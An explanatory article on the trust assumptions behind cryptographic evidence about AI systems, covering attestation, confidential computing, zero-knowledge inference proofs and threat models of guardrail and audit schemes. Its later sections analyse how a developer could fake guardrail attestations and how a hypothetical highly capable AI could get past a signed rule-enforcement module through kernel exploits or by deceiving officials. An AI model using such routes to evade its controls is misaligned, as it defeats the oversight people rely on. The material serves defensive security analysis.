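# Trusted computing base assumptions behind cryptographic guarantees about AI systems

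## Trusted computing bases, signed evidence and the parties that check it

Developers of AI systems can attach cryptographic evidence to claims about them, such as which model produced an answer, whether a safety filter ran, or whether an audit followed its stated procedure. The evidence is a signature or a mathematical proof that an outsider can check by computer. It supports the claim only if certain hardware, software, keys and people behave as expected. Security engineers call these the trusted computing base, or TCB.

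For example, a developer who runs an AI agent on a rented cloud server may tell a user that a response came from model M after guardrail G had run. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's outputs and intermediate steps. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a careless or dishonest developer can make this claim false by skipping the guardrail or running a modified one. The response may also have come from a different model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, observes that the client of a hosted model receives only text and cannot tell which model wrote it. The user cannot simply ask to inspect the agent, because it is the developer's private property.

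### What "trusted" means

The term TCB comes from American military computing. The Department of Defense (1985) defined it in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known to engineers as the Orange Book, as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy. The National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* dates the first version of the Orange Book to 15 August 1983, but the idea is older. A 1972 study for the US Air Force proposed a mechanism to check every access that a program makes to data. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The term itself was in use by 1979, when "Trusted Computing Base" appeared in the title of a MITRE Corporation report.

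The Orange Book calls for a trusted computing base (TCB) that is as simple as its job allows, because confidence in it falls as its code grows. Anything outside the TCB can then misbehave without breaking the protection. The Orange Book also notes that enforcement depends on administrators entering the right settings, such as a user's clearance. For a claim about an AI system, the TCB is broader and consists of all the hardware, software, keys and people whose failure could make the claim false without anyone noticing.

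"Trusted" is an unfortunate term here because it describes exposure to a component's failure, whereas in ordinary speech it is praise. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson describes an NSA employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat as "trusted but not trustworthy". Gollmann (2006) writes in *Why Trust is Bad for Security* that trusted components are those that "can hurt you", and that TCBs "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". Calling a chip part of the TCB therefore means that it can break the claim, and judging whether it will requires separate evidence.

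The older theory also assumed that the person relying on a boundary controlled the layer beneath it. An operating system could keep programs apart because it ran below them. On a rented server, someone else runs the layer below. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by a security practitioner, argues that shrinking the TCB is therefore no longer enough, because the user also needs proof that the smaller TCB is what is actually running.

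### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Such proof begins with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-384 produces 384 bits whether the input is one page of memory or a whole operating system. Changing a single byte of the input changes the output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore identify a program exactly.

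A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, the signer keeps a private key secret and can publish the matching public key. The signer hashes a message and applies the private key to the hash, and anyone with the public key can check the result. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has altered it since. It gives no assurance that the information was true. The assurance also depends on the private key staying secret, because a thief with a copy can produce signatures that pass the same check.

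A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. The key that signed the certificate may need a certificate of its own, so certificates form chains. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe the chain for AMD's server processors in *AMD SEV-SNP*. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family. The family key signs a certificate for each chip, and the chip's own key, called the attestation key, signs evidence about what the machine has loaded. The chip derives the attestation key from the firmware version and secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon at the factory.

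The root key at the top of the chain signs its own certificate, which proves nothing, so whoever checks the chain must already hold a genuine copy of that certificate. The root key is a root of trust, which means that it starts the chain and nothing earlier authenticates it. Gollmann quotes an industry glossary that defines roots of trust as components that must behave as expected "because their misbehaviour cannot be detected".

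### One attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of its software to a distant party. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave the parties their standard names and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334. The attester, which in the example is the developer's server, produces the evidence. The verifier appraises it, and the relying party, here the user, acts on the verifier's result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence, as AMD does through its certificates. Someone must also supply reference values, the hashes the verifier should find. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and a developer that both supplied the reference values and ran the verifier would be assessing its own server.

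Suppose the developer runs the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. With AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, the TEE holds a whole virtual machine, which engineers call a confidential virtual machine. On AMD's chips a small separate processor loads its memory page by page, and for each page it computes:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384 of the page, address, page type, permissions)

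The last digest is the measurement. Each step includes the result of the previous one, so loading the same pages in a different order, or at different addresses, gives a different measurement. Asad and colleagues explain that in a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial file system and the processor's starting state. It leaves out everything the machine loads after boot, which normally includes a large model's weights, read from disk. The measurement can therefore cover M and G only indirectly, through measured code that contains their hashes and loads nothing that does not match.

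Next the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The virtual machine puts the nonce in a 64-byte field of the attestation report, and the chip signs the report with its attestation key. If the report contains the nonce, the verifier can conclude that the chip signed it after the nonce was sent and that it is not a replay of an old report. This property is called freshness. However, Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. AMD's measurement is taken at launch, so a virtual machine that an intruder took over after launch can still return a fresh report with a correct measurement.

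The same field can carry a hash of any other data the virtual machine commits to. If it holds a hash of the public key that secures the user's connection, the user knows that the connection ends inside the attested machine. It could also hold a hash of a short document that names M, G and the response. The chip signs the field without interpreting it, so the accuracy of its contents depends on the measured code that wrote them.

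The verifier then follows the certificates up to the root, looks for revoked ones and checks the signature. These checks establish only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. The verifier must still compare the measurement with the reference value, confirm that debugging access is off, reject old firmware and match the nonce. To obtain the reference value, somebody has to rebuild the software and produce exactly the same bytes, and a stray timestamp in one file prevents a match. A match only identifies the software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a hash means something to a customer once it is tied to something like an audit. For G, this means somebody must have read it and found that it filters what its developer says it filters.

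Finally, the verifier issues a signed attestation result, and the user's software accepts or rejects the response. RFC 9334 allows two routes. In the "passport model", the attester collects the result and presents it to the relying party. In the "background-check model", the relying party forwards the raw evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. In both models, the relying party needs only the verifier's public key, not the details of every chip on the market. But everything the user believes about the system then depends on the verifier's signature, and the RFC assumes that nobody has compromised the verifier. A cautious relying party can first demand that the verifier attest to its own state, though somebody must then check that evidence too.

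Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential-computing company, list what the user must trust: AMD's manufacturing, its handling of root keys, its firmware, its certificate service, the cryptographic algorithms, and the code inside the virtual machine, including any bugs. The user must also trust the company that houses the server not to physically attack the chip. In most clouds, that company also runs the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor, so the user doesn't have to trust that software but still has to trust the company's staff with physical access to the server.

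### Where the GPU joins in

Model M does most of its arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and its own attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces a chain of five certificates from NVIDIA's root to the individual GPU, which derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The attestation procedure resembles the processor's. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU signs a report containing the verifier's nonce, and the verifier requests the reference values for the driver and firmware in the report from an NVIDIA service. NVIDIA is therefore both the endorser and the supplier of reference values.

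A GPU report by itself shows that a genuine GPU is in its protected mode, but not that this GPU is serving the user's virtual machine. Designers close this gap by having the processor lead the attestation. *C8s* (2026) describes the processor as the trust anchor and places the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the whole machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) embeds the GPU's report in the user-data field of the signed Intel TDX report, so that one signature covers both. RFC 9334 calls such an assembly a composite device with a lead attester. Traffic between the two chips is encrypted, and according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates.

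The arrangement brings a second vendor's keys, firmware and servers into the TCB. It also relies more on the processor's signature than on the GPU's, because someone who could forge the processor's report could pair a real GPU report from one machine with an unprotected virtual machine on another.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can also try to support the claim without special hardware. It publishes a commitment to M's weights, a short value (often a hash) that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed weights produce exactly that answer when run on the user's prompt. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the user needs only the public commitment to check the proof.

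*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists three properties that such a system must have. An honest prover can always convince an honest checker (completeness). A dishonest prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability (soundness). The checker learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

This method removes the chip maker, the attestation key and the server's owner from the TCB for the correctness of the answer. A tampered server can fail to produce a proof, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. Solberg writes that among the available kinds of evidence, only a cryptographic proof gives a guarantee that "rests on cryptographic assumptions alone". That is true of the mathematics, but in use the TCB still contains the program that checks the proof, the machine that runs this program (the verifier host), and the code that turned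 "model M" into equations. Solberg reports that the protocol of Anthropic's proof system FlashProve has machine-checked proofs of soundness and zero knowledge, but the programs that implement it have only been tested.

The statement may also be narrower than the user thinks. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, stress that a proof with private weights ties the output only to whatever the provider committed to. A provider can commit to a small model padded to the dimensions of a large one, and every proof will be valid. Someone other than the prover therefore has to establish that the commitment is to M. The proof also doesn't cover guardrail G unless the statement includes G's computation.

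Trusted hardware has so far been faster than cryptographic proofs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) put the slowdown from proofs at "several orders of magnitude". Solberg's more recent system reduces this to 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute the same tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge and suit models whose weights are already public.

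### Three ways for the evidence to fail

In key exfiltration, an attacker copies an attestation key out of the chip and can then sign a report with any measurement, from any computer. The certificates are valid and the nonce matches, so the user receives confirmation of M and G while another program writes the answers. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that anyone who compromises the factory process that installs the keys can forge evidence.

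A report can also be false when the signing key has not leaked. If someone interferes with the way the hardware measures or protects code, a genuine chip can sign a measurement that does not describe the code in its memory. Issuing a new key would not fix this.

An attacker can also take over the verifier host instead of the server. The attestation result is then "pass" whether the evidence is sound, forged or missing. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this failure if the user relies on the verdict without checking the proof.

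## Theory: why a cryptographic guarantee is only as strong as its assumptions

A cryptographic theorem bounds the chance that an attacker succeeds, assuming the attacker can make only a fixed list of moves. A false claim can therefore be accepted without contradicting any theorem if a thief uses a stolen attestation key, a chip reports a false measurement, or the verifier host always answers "pass".

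### The forgery game

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called signature schemes "secure" without specifying against what. Their definition is a game between a signer and an attacker. The signer generates a key pair and publishes the public key. The attacker may then ask the signer to sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies. It wins if it produces a valid signature on any message the signer has not signed, even a meaningless one. The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has a negligible probability of winning, which means the probability shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the key length k grows.

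This attack model gives the attacker considerable power. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind a notary who must sign more or less whatever people bring in. But the attacker, whom they describe as "restricted to using the signature scheme in a natural manner", starts without the secret key and can get it only by calculating it from the public key and the signatures. The model excludes copying the key from a backup or reading it out of a chip with laboratory equipment, so the theorem gives no bound on how often these attacks succeed.

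The definition also never counts a signature made by the real signer as a forgery, whatever the message. This matters for attestation because a genuine chip might sign a measurement that does not match its memory. The definition treats that as a signing request the attacker is allowed to make, so the theorem still holds even though the user has been deceived.

Cryptographic guarantees also depend on mathematical assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone who could forge their signatures could also factor one of the signer's public numbers, each the product of two large primes. Forgery is therefore hard if factoring is hard, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Such assumptions can fail. For four of the eleven earlier proposals that Goldwasser's team reviewed, someone had already found a way to sign any message without the secret key. For three others, an attacker who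 chose the messages could work out the secret key from the signatures. Today's standard algorithms, unlike those proposals, have been scrutinized for decades, although AI laboratories reported new weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms in late 2026.

### Soundness, and a definition for language models

Soundness is the matching property for proofs. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, defines it for a system that proves, layer by layer, that a language model produced a given output. The attacker is the model's provider, who runs the servers and may swap in a cheaper model, make up an output or try to forge a proof. Write W for the model's weights, c_W for the public commitment to them, and f_W(x) for the output that the model should give on input x. Integrity means that for any provider with a realistic computing budget who submits a wrong output y* (so y* ≠ f_W(x)) with a proof π*,

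Pr[V(π*, x, y*, c_W) = accept] ≤ negl(λ)

where V is the verifier's algorithm, λ is the security parameter (128 in the paper's worked example) and negl is a negligible function.

The symbols V, c_W and f_W each involve an assumption. V is the algorithm as written, run honestly on the inputs shown, so the inequality does not cover a program that an intruder has put in its place. c_W is whatever commitment the provider announced, which may be to the wrong model, so Wang calls for a trusted public registry of commitments. f_W is the computation that the programmers encoded as equations, which may differ from the model's.

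The full theorem rests on four explicit assumptions. Three are ordinary cryptographic ones: the proof system is sound, nobody can open a commitment to two different values, and nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The fourth is that the equations for every layer encode that layer's arithmetic faithfully. No hardness assumption can guarantee this, and programming mistakes in such encodings have broken soundness in real proof systems.

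If all four assumptions hold, the bound on the probability of failure is tiny. A model with L layers needs L + 2 proofs, because the input and output steps each have their own. Wang counts three possible cryptographic failures per proof, each with a probability of at most 2^-128, so the total is at most 3(L + 2) × 2^-128. For 32 layers, this is 102 × 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-37. The paper's appendix repeats the calculation for 12 layers and gets 1.2 × 10^-37, but incorrectly reports that this rounds to 3 × 10^-37. The error is harmless at this scale.

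Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such slips imply for very small probabilities. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, for which a scientific report might give odds of one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability that matters is

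P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues considered one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess, since hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong even with lives at stake. The same formula applies to NanoZK. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the equations misdescribe some layer in a way a provider could exploit would be more than thirty orders of magnitude larger than the cryptographic error.

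### Adding up the ways to fail

The same sum works for an attested claim once it includes the rest of the trusted computing base. Suppose that a developer falsely claims that model M answered after guardrail G had run, and the user's software accepts. Then at least one of four things has happened:

- C: somebody broke the cryptography itself.
- K: the attacker had a copy of the attestation key.
- H: genuine hardware signed a false measurement.
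- V: the attacker controlled the verifier or its host.

If none of them had happened, the check would have failed. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

P(accepted | claim false) ≤ P(C) + P(K) + P(H) + P(V)

with each term on the right also taken for the case where the claim is false. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It doesn't require the failures to be independent.

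Suppose the chance of breaking the cryptography is 2^-128, of key theft 1%, of a false measurement 2% and of a compromised verifier 0.5%. The percentages are invented for illustration. Added together, these give an upper bound of 3.5% on the chance that the guarantee fails. (If the failures were independent, the exact figure would be 3.47%.) Doubling the key length, so that the first term falls to 2^-256, changes the total only at about the fortieth decimal place. Halving the chance of a false measurement lowers the total to 2.5%.

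A zero-knowledge proof removes K and H from the sum, leaves V, and adds a term for faults in the equations or the proof software.

The cryptography is still useful, because without a signature the developer could lie simply by typing a different model name. To lie despite a signature, the developer has to achieve C, K, H or V, and C is out of reach as far as anyone knows. However, the sum is a bound only if the list is complete, so a wrong reference value or an ineffective guardrail needs its own term.

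### What a passed check should do to belief

The 3.5% is the chance that a false claim passes. A user who has just seen a claim pass wants to know the reverse, the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, given a prior, which is the user's estimate before the check. Suppose that the prior chance of a false claim is 10% and that true claims always pass. Then

P(false | accepted) = (0.10 × 0.035) / (0.10 × 0.035 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.004

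so the check has lowered the user's doubt from 10% to about 0.4%, which is a good return on one signature.

Suppose that any developer who wants to lie can always forge the evidence, perhaps because someone is selling extracted keys. False claims then pass as reliably as true ones, and the result is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 10%. The user has learned nothing, even though every certificate was valid and every nonce matched.

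These two cases differ in the chance of compromise given that the claimant is lying. Using an overall rate instead, such as the share of all servers with leaked keys, can give a badly wrong answer because compromise isn't random. Only a developer who skipped the guardrail has a reason to steal a key. Suppose that 3.5% of all servers are compromised, and that all of them belong to the 10% of developers who lie. A liar's chance of passing is then 35%, and the chance that an accepted claim is false is 0.035 / 0.935, or 3.7%. That is nearly ten times the earlier answer, where 3.5% was the compromise rate among liars.

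The probability to assign to a forged attestation therefore depends on who is making the claim, what they would gain from lying and what they can physically reach. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) points out that today's server TEEs are not designed to resist physical attack, so the probability should be higher for a developer who attests from a machine in its own building than for one who rents from a cloud company with no stake in the claim. The paper also notes that nothing in the protocol would prevent a chip manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. Most liars could not do this, but the agency's chance of success is close to one, and a regulator who uses attestation to check on a government's AI project should use the agency's probability.

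### What redundancy buys

One response is to require more than one signature. In threshold signing, as Allen and colleagues describe it, several parties hold shares of one private key. A minimum number of them must cooperate to sign, and nobody reassembles the key. A simpler version gives each party its own key and requires, for example, two valid signatures out of three.

Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing any given signer. With a single signer, the chance of a false signature is 5%. A two-of-three scheme fails if the attacker captures exactly two signers or all three, and if the captures are independent this has probability

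3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%, about a seventh of the single-signer risk.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Three signers may use the same make of chip, the same signing library or the same system administrator. Add a 1% chance of a shared cause that delivers all of them at once, and the figure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.007, or about 1.7%. More than half of the remaining risk now comes from the shared cause, and adding signers doesn't reduce it:

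| Signatures required | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

After the first few signers, money is better spent on making the signers different from one another than on adding more. Ord and colleagues give the same advice about risk estimates, where a second argument helps to the extent that it is independent of the first.

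Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising here than adding more of the same kind. Allen and colleagues observe that TEEs require trust in the manufacturer and the absence of side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like), that computation shared among several parties requires that not enough of them collude to break it, and that zero-knowledge proofs require none of these conditions. A user who demanded both an attestation and a proof would be fooled only if both failed, and processor flaws are largely independent of bugs in a proof system. If the attestation fails with probability 3% and the proof independently fails with probability 1%, both fail 0.03% of the time. But if one verifier host checks both, and there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker controls it, the user's chance of being fooled rises to about 0.5%.

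Threshold signing also protects only the act of signing. If three honest signers all certify a measurement from the same machine, and that measurement is false, they will all produce valid signatures on a false statement.

### Dates on signatures

An auditor may be reading evidence signed long before the signing key was stolen. A signature by itself can't show that it predates the theft, because its only date is the one the signer wrote, and the thief can write any date. NIST (2009) warned in a guideline on the timeliness of signatures that a signing time inside a message gives no assurance unless the time itself can be trusted. The warning still holds, although NIST (2025) proposed withdrawing the guideline because outside standards now cover timestamping more fully, and NIST withdrew it that July.

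A single stolen attestation key can make years of AI audit records unreliable. If a developer files a signed attestation every week from January and a thief copies the key in June, an auditor who later opens the January file cannot tell whether the chip signed it in January or the thief forged it after the theft. The nonce doesn't help, because the auditor has only a transcript, and anyone who holds the key can invent a nonce and sign a matching report.

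The usual remedy is an independent witness. IETF's *RFC 3161* (2001) specifies a time-stamping authority, a third party that signs a statement that certain data existed before a certain time. With such a timestamp, a signature can still count as evidence after its certificate is revoked. According to Pinkas in *RFC 3628*, the timestamp must fall within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation.

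A thief can still forge signatures between the theft of a key and its revocation. If the thief copies the key in June and the manufacturer revokes the certificate in September, a signature timestamped in July meets both of Pinkas's conditions but may still be forged. The safe cut-off is the date of the theft, which the victim often doesn't know. The timestamping authority's key and clock also become part of the trusted computing base, although an auditor can get some of the benefit of a threshold scheme by using two unrelated authorities.

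Zero-knowledge proofs depend less on reliable dates because the prover has no signing key to steal, but dates can still matter. Wang notes that NanoZK would not withstand a quantum computer, since it relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Once such a machine exists, a NanoZK proof will provide little assurance unless a trustworthy timestamp shows that it was made earlier.

### An attacker with unlimited intelligence

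Some researchers hope that cryptography can hold even against an AI far more capable than people. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; not the Wang of NanoZK) makes the strongest version of this case. It places a small, fully predictable program, the rule enforcement module, between an AI and whatever it controls, such as a car's steering and brakes. The module checks every command and replaces any that breaks the rules, and digital signatures protect both the module and the rules from alteration. The paper assumes the attacker is an AI that aims to cause a catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", including knowledge of the system's full source code and every vulnerability in it.

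They argue that a cryptographic guarantee holds however intelligent the AI is, provided that the hardness assumptions are valid and the keys have not leaked. The AI can then only try every possible key. They calculate that if each of 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor, with every core testing one key per clock cycle, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years.

The arithmetic for trying every key is right, but faster attacks are known against the signatures they use. A public key contains enough information to determine the secret key, and how fast anyone can extract it is an open question. For RSA, which is on their list of algorithms, the attacker factors a public number. For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, known methods take roughly 2^128 steps rather than 2^256. Both attacks are still far beyond any existing computer, but the safety margin depends on nobody having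 found a faster method, and an attacker with unlimited intelligence might find one.

The proviso about keys matters more. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the AI and the system it controls run on separate devices, and that the AI attacks only through software and networks, never by tampering with hardware. Signature checks on the operating system and the module as they load rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the controller. The signing keys are stored on USB devices that never export them, and people plug these devices into terminals that stay offline.

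The paper considers nine attack paths, including a compromised operating system, a compromised platform and a leaked key, and most of its answers rely on one another. To bypass the module, the AI would have to subvert the operating system, but the platform protects the operating system, the module and the signing software. The rules are safe if the module, the signing software and the keys are. These arguments depend on two claims, that the platform can protect itself and that the keys cannot leave their chips, and the paper relies on its exclusion of hardware attacks to defend both. The formal proof assumes that the platform works correctly. It shows that if the platform and the keys are secure, an AI cannot get an altered module or rule file loaded, however intelligent it is.

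Making an attacker search 2^256 keys is useful protection, but the attacker can target the key or the host instead, without touching any hardware. A signature check at loading time confirms that the operating system is the one its makers signed, but not that it is free of bugs. Wang and colleagues' prototype runs Linux, and their threat model assumes the AI knows every bug in it. An exploit against the running system leaves the signed files on disk unchanged, so their hashes still match, and the AI can then send commands to the brakes without a key. Wang and colleagues tested the prototype by altering signed files, which it refused to load or read, and by having an unauthorised process try to open the control port, which the kernel blocked. They did not test an attack on the kernel itself. They propose formally verifying the module, and they list protecting the software it depends on as future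 work.

The signing keys have a similar weakness. Even if a key never leaves its chip, the chip signs whatever hash the terminal sends it. Malware on the terminal could show the official a harmless rule and send the hash of a dangerous one. This would not count as a forgery under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition. Keeping the terminal offline makes the attack harder, but somebody still has to carry new rules to it.

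In the union bound, a more intelligent AI barely changes P(C) unless it finds better algorithms, but it raises P(K), P(H) and P(V), because those depend on how good the attacker is at finding mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several authorised people, which would reduce the risk from any one stolen key or careless official. But their threat model also allows the AI to use deception, and a lie that convinces one official might convince all of them.

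## Threat models: what AI safety schemes ask the reader to trust

In a threat model, a designer lists the attackers that a system should withstand and those it may ignore. A published scheme's threat model is good evidence about its trusted computing base, because designers have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own work.

Four recent schemes cover most of the claims a developer might want to make. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs a safety benchmark inside a TEE, so users can later confirm they are talking to the model that received the score. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applies the same idea to a guardrail. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, and Anthropic's companion post from the same month, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual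 Machines*, sketch a service that keeps prompts and model weights encrypted except on approved servers. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that logs what AI agents do on a personal computer.

| Scheme | Claim | Who holds the signing key | Who runs the verifier | What the designers exclude or leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | This answer came from a model with this audit score | The TEE vendor (Amazon in the prototype) | The user or a regulator, with the help of a public log | Denial of service; a dishonest TEE vendor |
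| Proof-of-Guardrail | This response passed through guardrail G | Amazon | Any user, offline | Leaked keys or false measurements at Amazon; jailbreaks of G; dishonest outside services |
| Anthropic | Only approved servers can read prompts and weights | A security chip (TPM) in the server | A keyserver; outside parties might run others | Physical attacks and a hostile hypervisor, which the cloud company must prevent |
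| Zhang | This log is complete and unaltered | The logging program on the user's computer | Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the log's root hash | Anyone with administrator access; faulty hardware |

None of the four schemes defends against the loss of its signing key. Governable AI, the rule-enforcement scheme in the previous section, also excludes hardware attacks from its threat model.

### The company that signs

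Schnabl and colleagues have the most ambitious goals. In their protocol, an auditor and a regulator first agree on the benchmark's code and questions. The auditor then loads these into a TEE in encrypted form, and the model's owner does the same with the weights. The TEE runs the benchmark and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. It publishes the statement in a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no changes. When the model later goes into service, another TEE checks that the weights it has loaded match the log, and signs a fresh statement for each answer. The paper sets six goals:

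- G1, model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- G2, audit verifiability: the attestation ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
- G3, confidentiality: the auditor never sees the weights, and the model's owner never sees the questions and so cannot train on them.
- G4, transparency: the hashes are public, and anyone can rebuild the TEE's software and inspect it.
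- G5, statelessness: nothing from one user's session survives into the next.
- G6, output verifiability: each answer comes with evidence of which model wrote it.

The paper considers two kinds of adversary. A1 controls the network and can intercept, alter or fake messages. A2 has physical or privileged access to the machine and can copy its memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state or exploit side channels. The paper relies almost entirely on the TEE's isolation and memory encryption against A2. It cites published attacks on such protections (later sections describe several) and notes that attestations identify the firmware and software, so users can reject a version after someone finds a flaw in it, though they have no warning before then. The published protocols also leave out replay prevention and key rotation, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real deployment would need.

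The paper recommends confidential computing as a way to use a cloud company that the user does not otherwise trust. This works best when a different firm makes the chip, because a crooked cloud employee would have to defeat that firm's hardware. The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, owns the data center, runs the hypervisor and holds the signing key, so a privileged insider would work for the same company that signs.

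Proof-of-Guardrail also runs on Nitro and states that it trusts Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. It argues that the developer already depends on Amazon for hosting, so the scheme adds no new party to trust. This argument is reasonable for the paper's demonstration, a Telegram chatbot, because Amazon has nothing to gain by lying about it, but it would be weak if the claim concerned one of Amazon's own models.

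Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors and letting each party choose which attestation to believe. This improves integrity but harms confidentiality, since every TEE needs a copy of the weights and the questions. Suppose two vendors' TEEs each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. A user who insists on both signatures is fooled only if both are broken, a 0.25% chance. But the secrets leak if either is broken, which raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 9.75%.

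Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its privacy-protecting AI service, to Google's data centres. According to Google Cloud, the machines use Intel TDX and NVIDIA's GPU protections, and NVIDIA says the GPUs are its Blackwell models. A privacy claim about one of these machines can therefore depend on keys at Intel and NVIDIA as well as on Apple's and Google's software. Because the vendors do different jobs and don't check one another's work, each extra vendor adds another way for the claim to fail.

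### The party that checks

A user of Proof-of-Guardrail can verify an attestation offline in about 5 milliseconds, but still needs the right measurement and some assurance about the guardrail. According to the paper, most casual users will probably rely on the judgement of a community of researchers instead of reading the code.

In Anthropic's design the verifier is a keyserver, which holds the keys that decrypt the model's weights and users' data. A server requests a key by sending an attestation, and the keyserver releases the key if the attestation meets its rules. Anthropic writes that the decision about which environments to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver". If a thief had an attestation key, the keyserver would send the weights' decryption key to a machine falsely attested as an approved server. Unlike a false claim about a guardrail, the theft of the weights could not be corrected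 afterwards.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the keyserver. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key-management service, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can rewrite the rule about who may decrypt, without forging anything. The owner could instead run a keyserver on its own machine, which removes that risk but requires the owner to build secure key storage and a correct attestation checker. The third option is to put the keyserver inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. A RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this for models that the most capable states might try to steal.

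The keyserver's list of approved measurements also needs upkeep. If it still contains an old version of the server software with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version on genuine hardware, obtain a validly signed attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Gloria Z expects this kind of neglect to be common, and would look first for skipped updates, ignored revocations and hash comparisons replaced with a check that does nothing.

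### What happens outside the attested code

Proof-of-Guardrail wraps the guardrail in a small open-source program, and the TEE measures both. To keep the developer's agent private, the program loads it later, so the measurement doesn't cover it. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The paper recommends restricting the private part to text prompts that cannot execute. Auditors of WhatsApp's private AI service also focused on inputs that the measurement didn't cover, as a later section describes.

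In the experiments, the guardrail's most important component, its content filter, ran outside the attested program. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and the program reached it through a commercial service, OpenRouter. The agent's own model, GPT-5.1, was also an outside service. The attestation could therefore show which services the program was written to call but not which model answered, although that was the sort of question users wanted attestation to settle. The paper leaves users to decide whether to trust these services.

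Another gap in the Telegram version is that the signed data contains a hash of the response but not of the user's question. A dishonest developer who relays the messages could present an attested answer to one question as the answer to another. The full design would prevent this by including a hash of the question.

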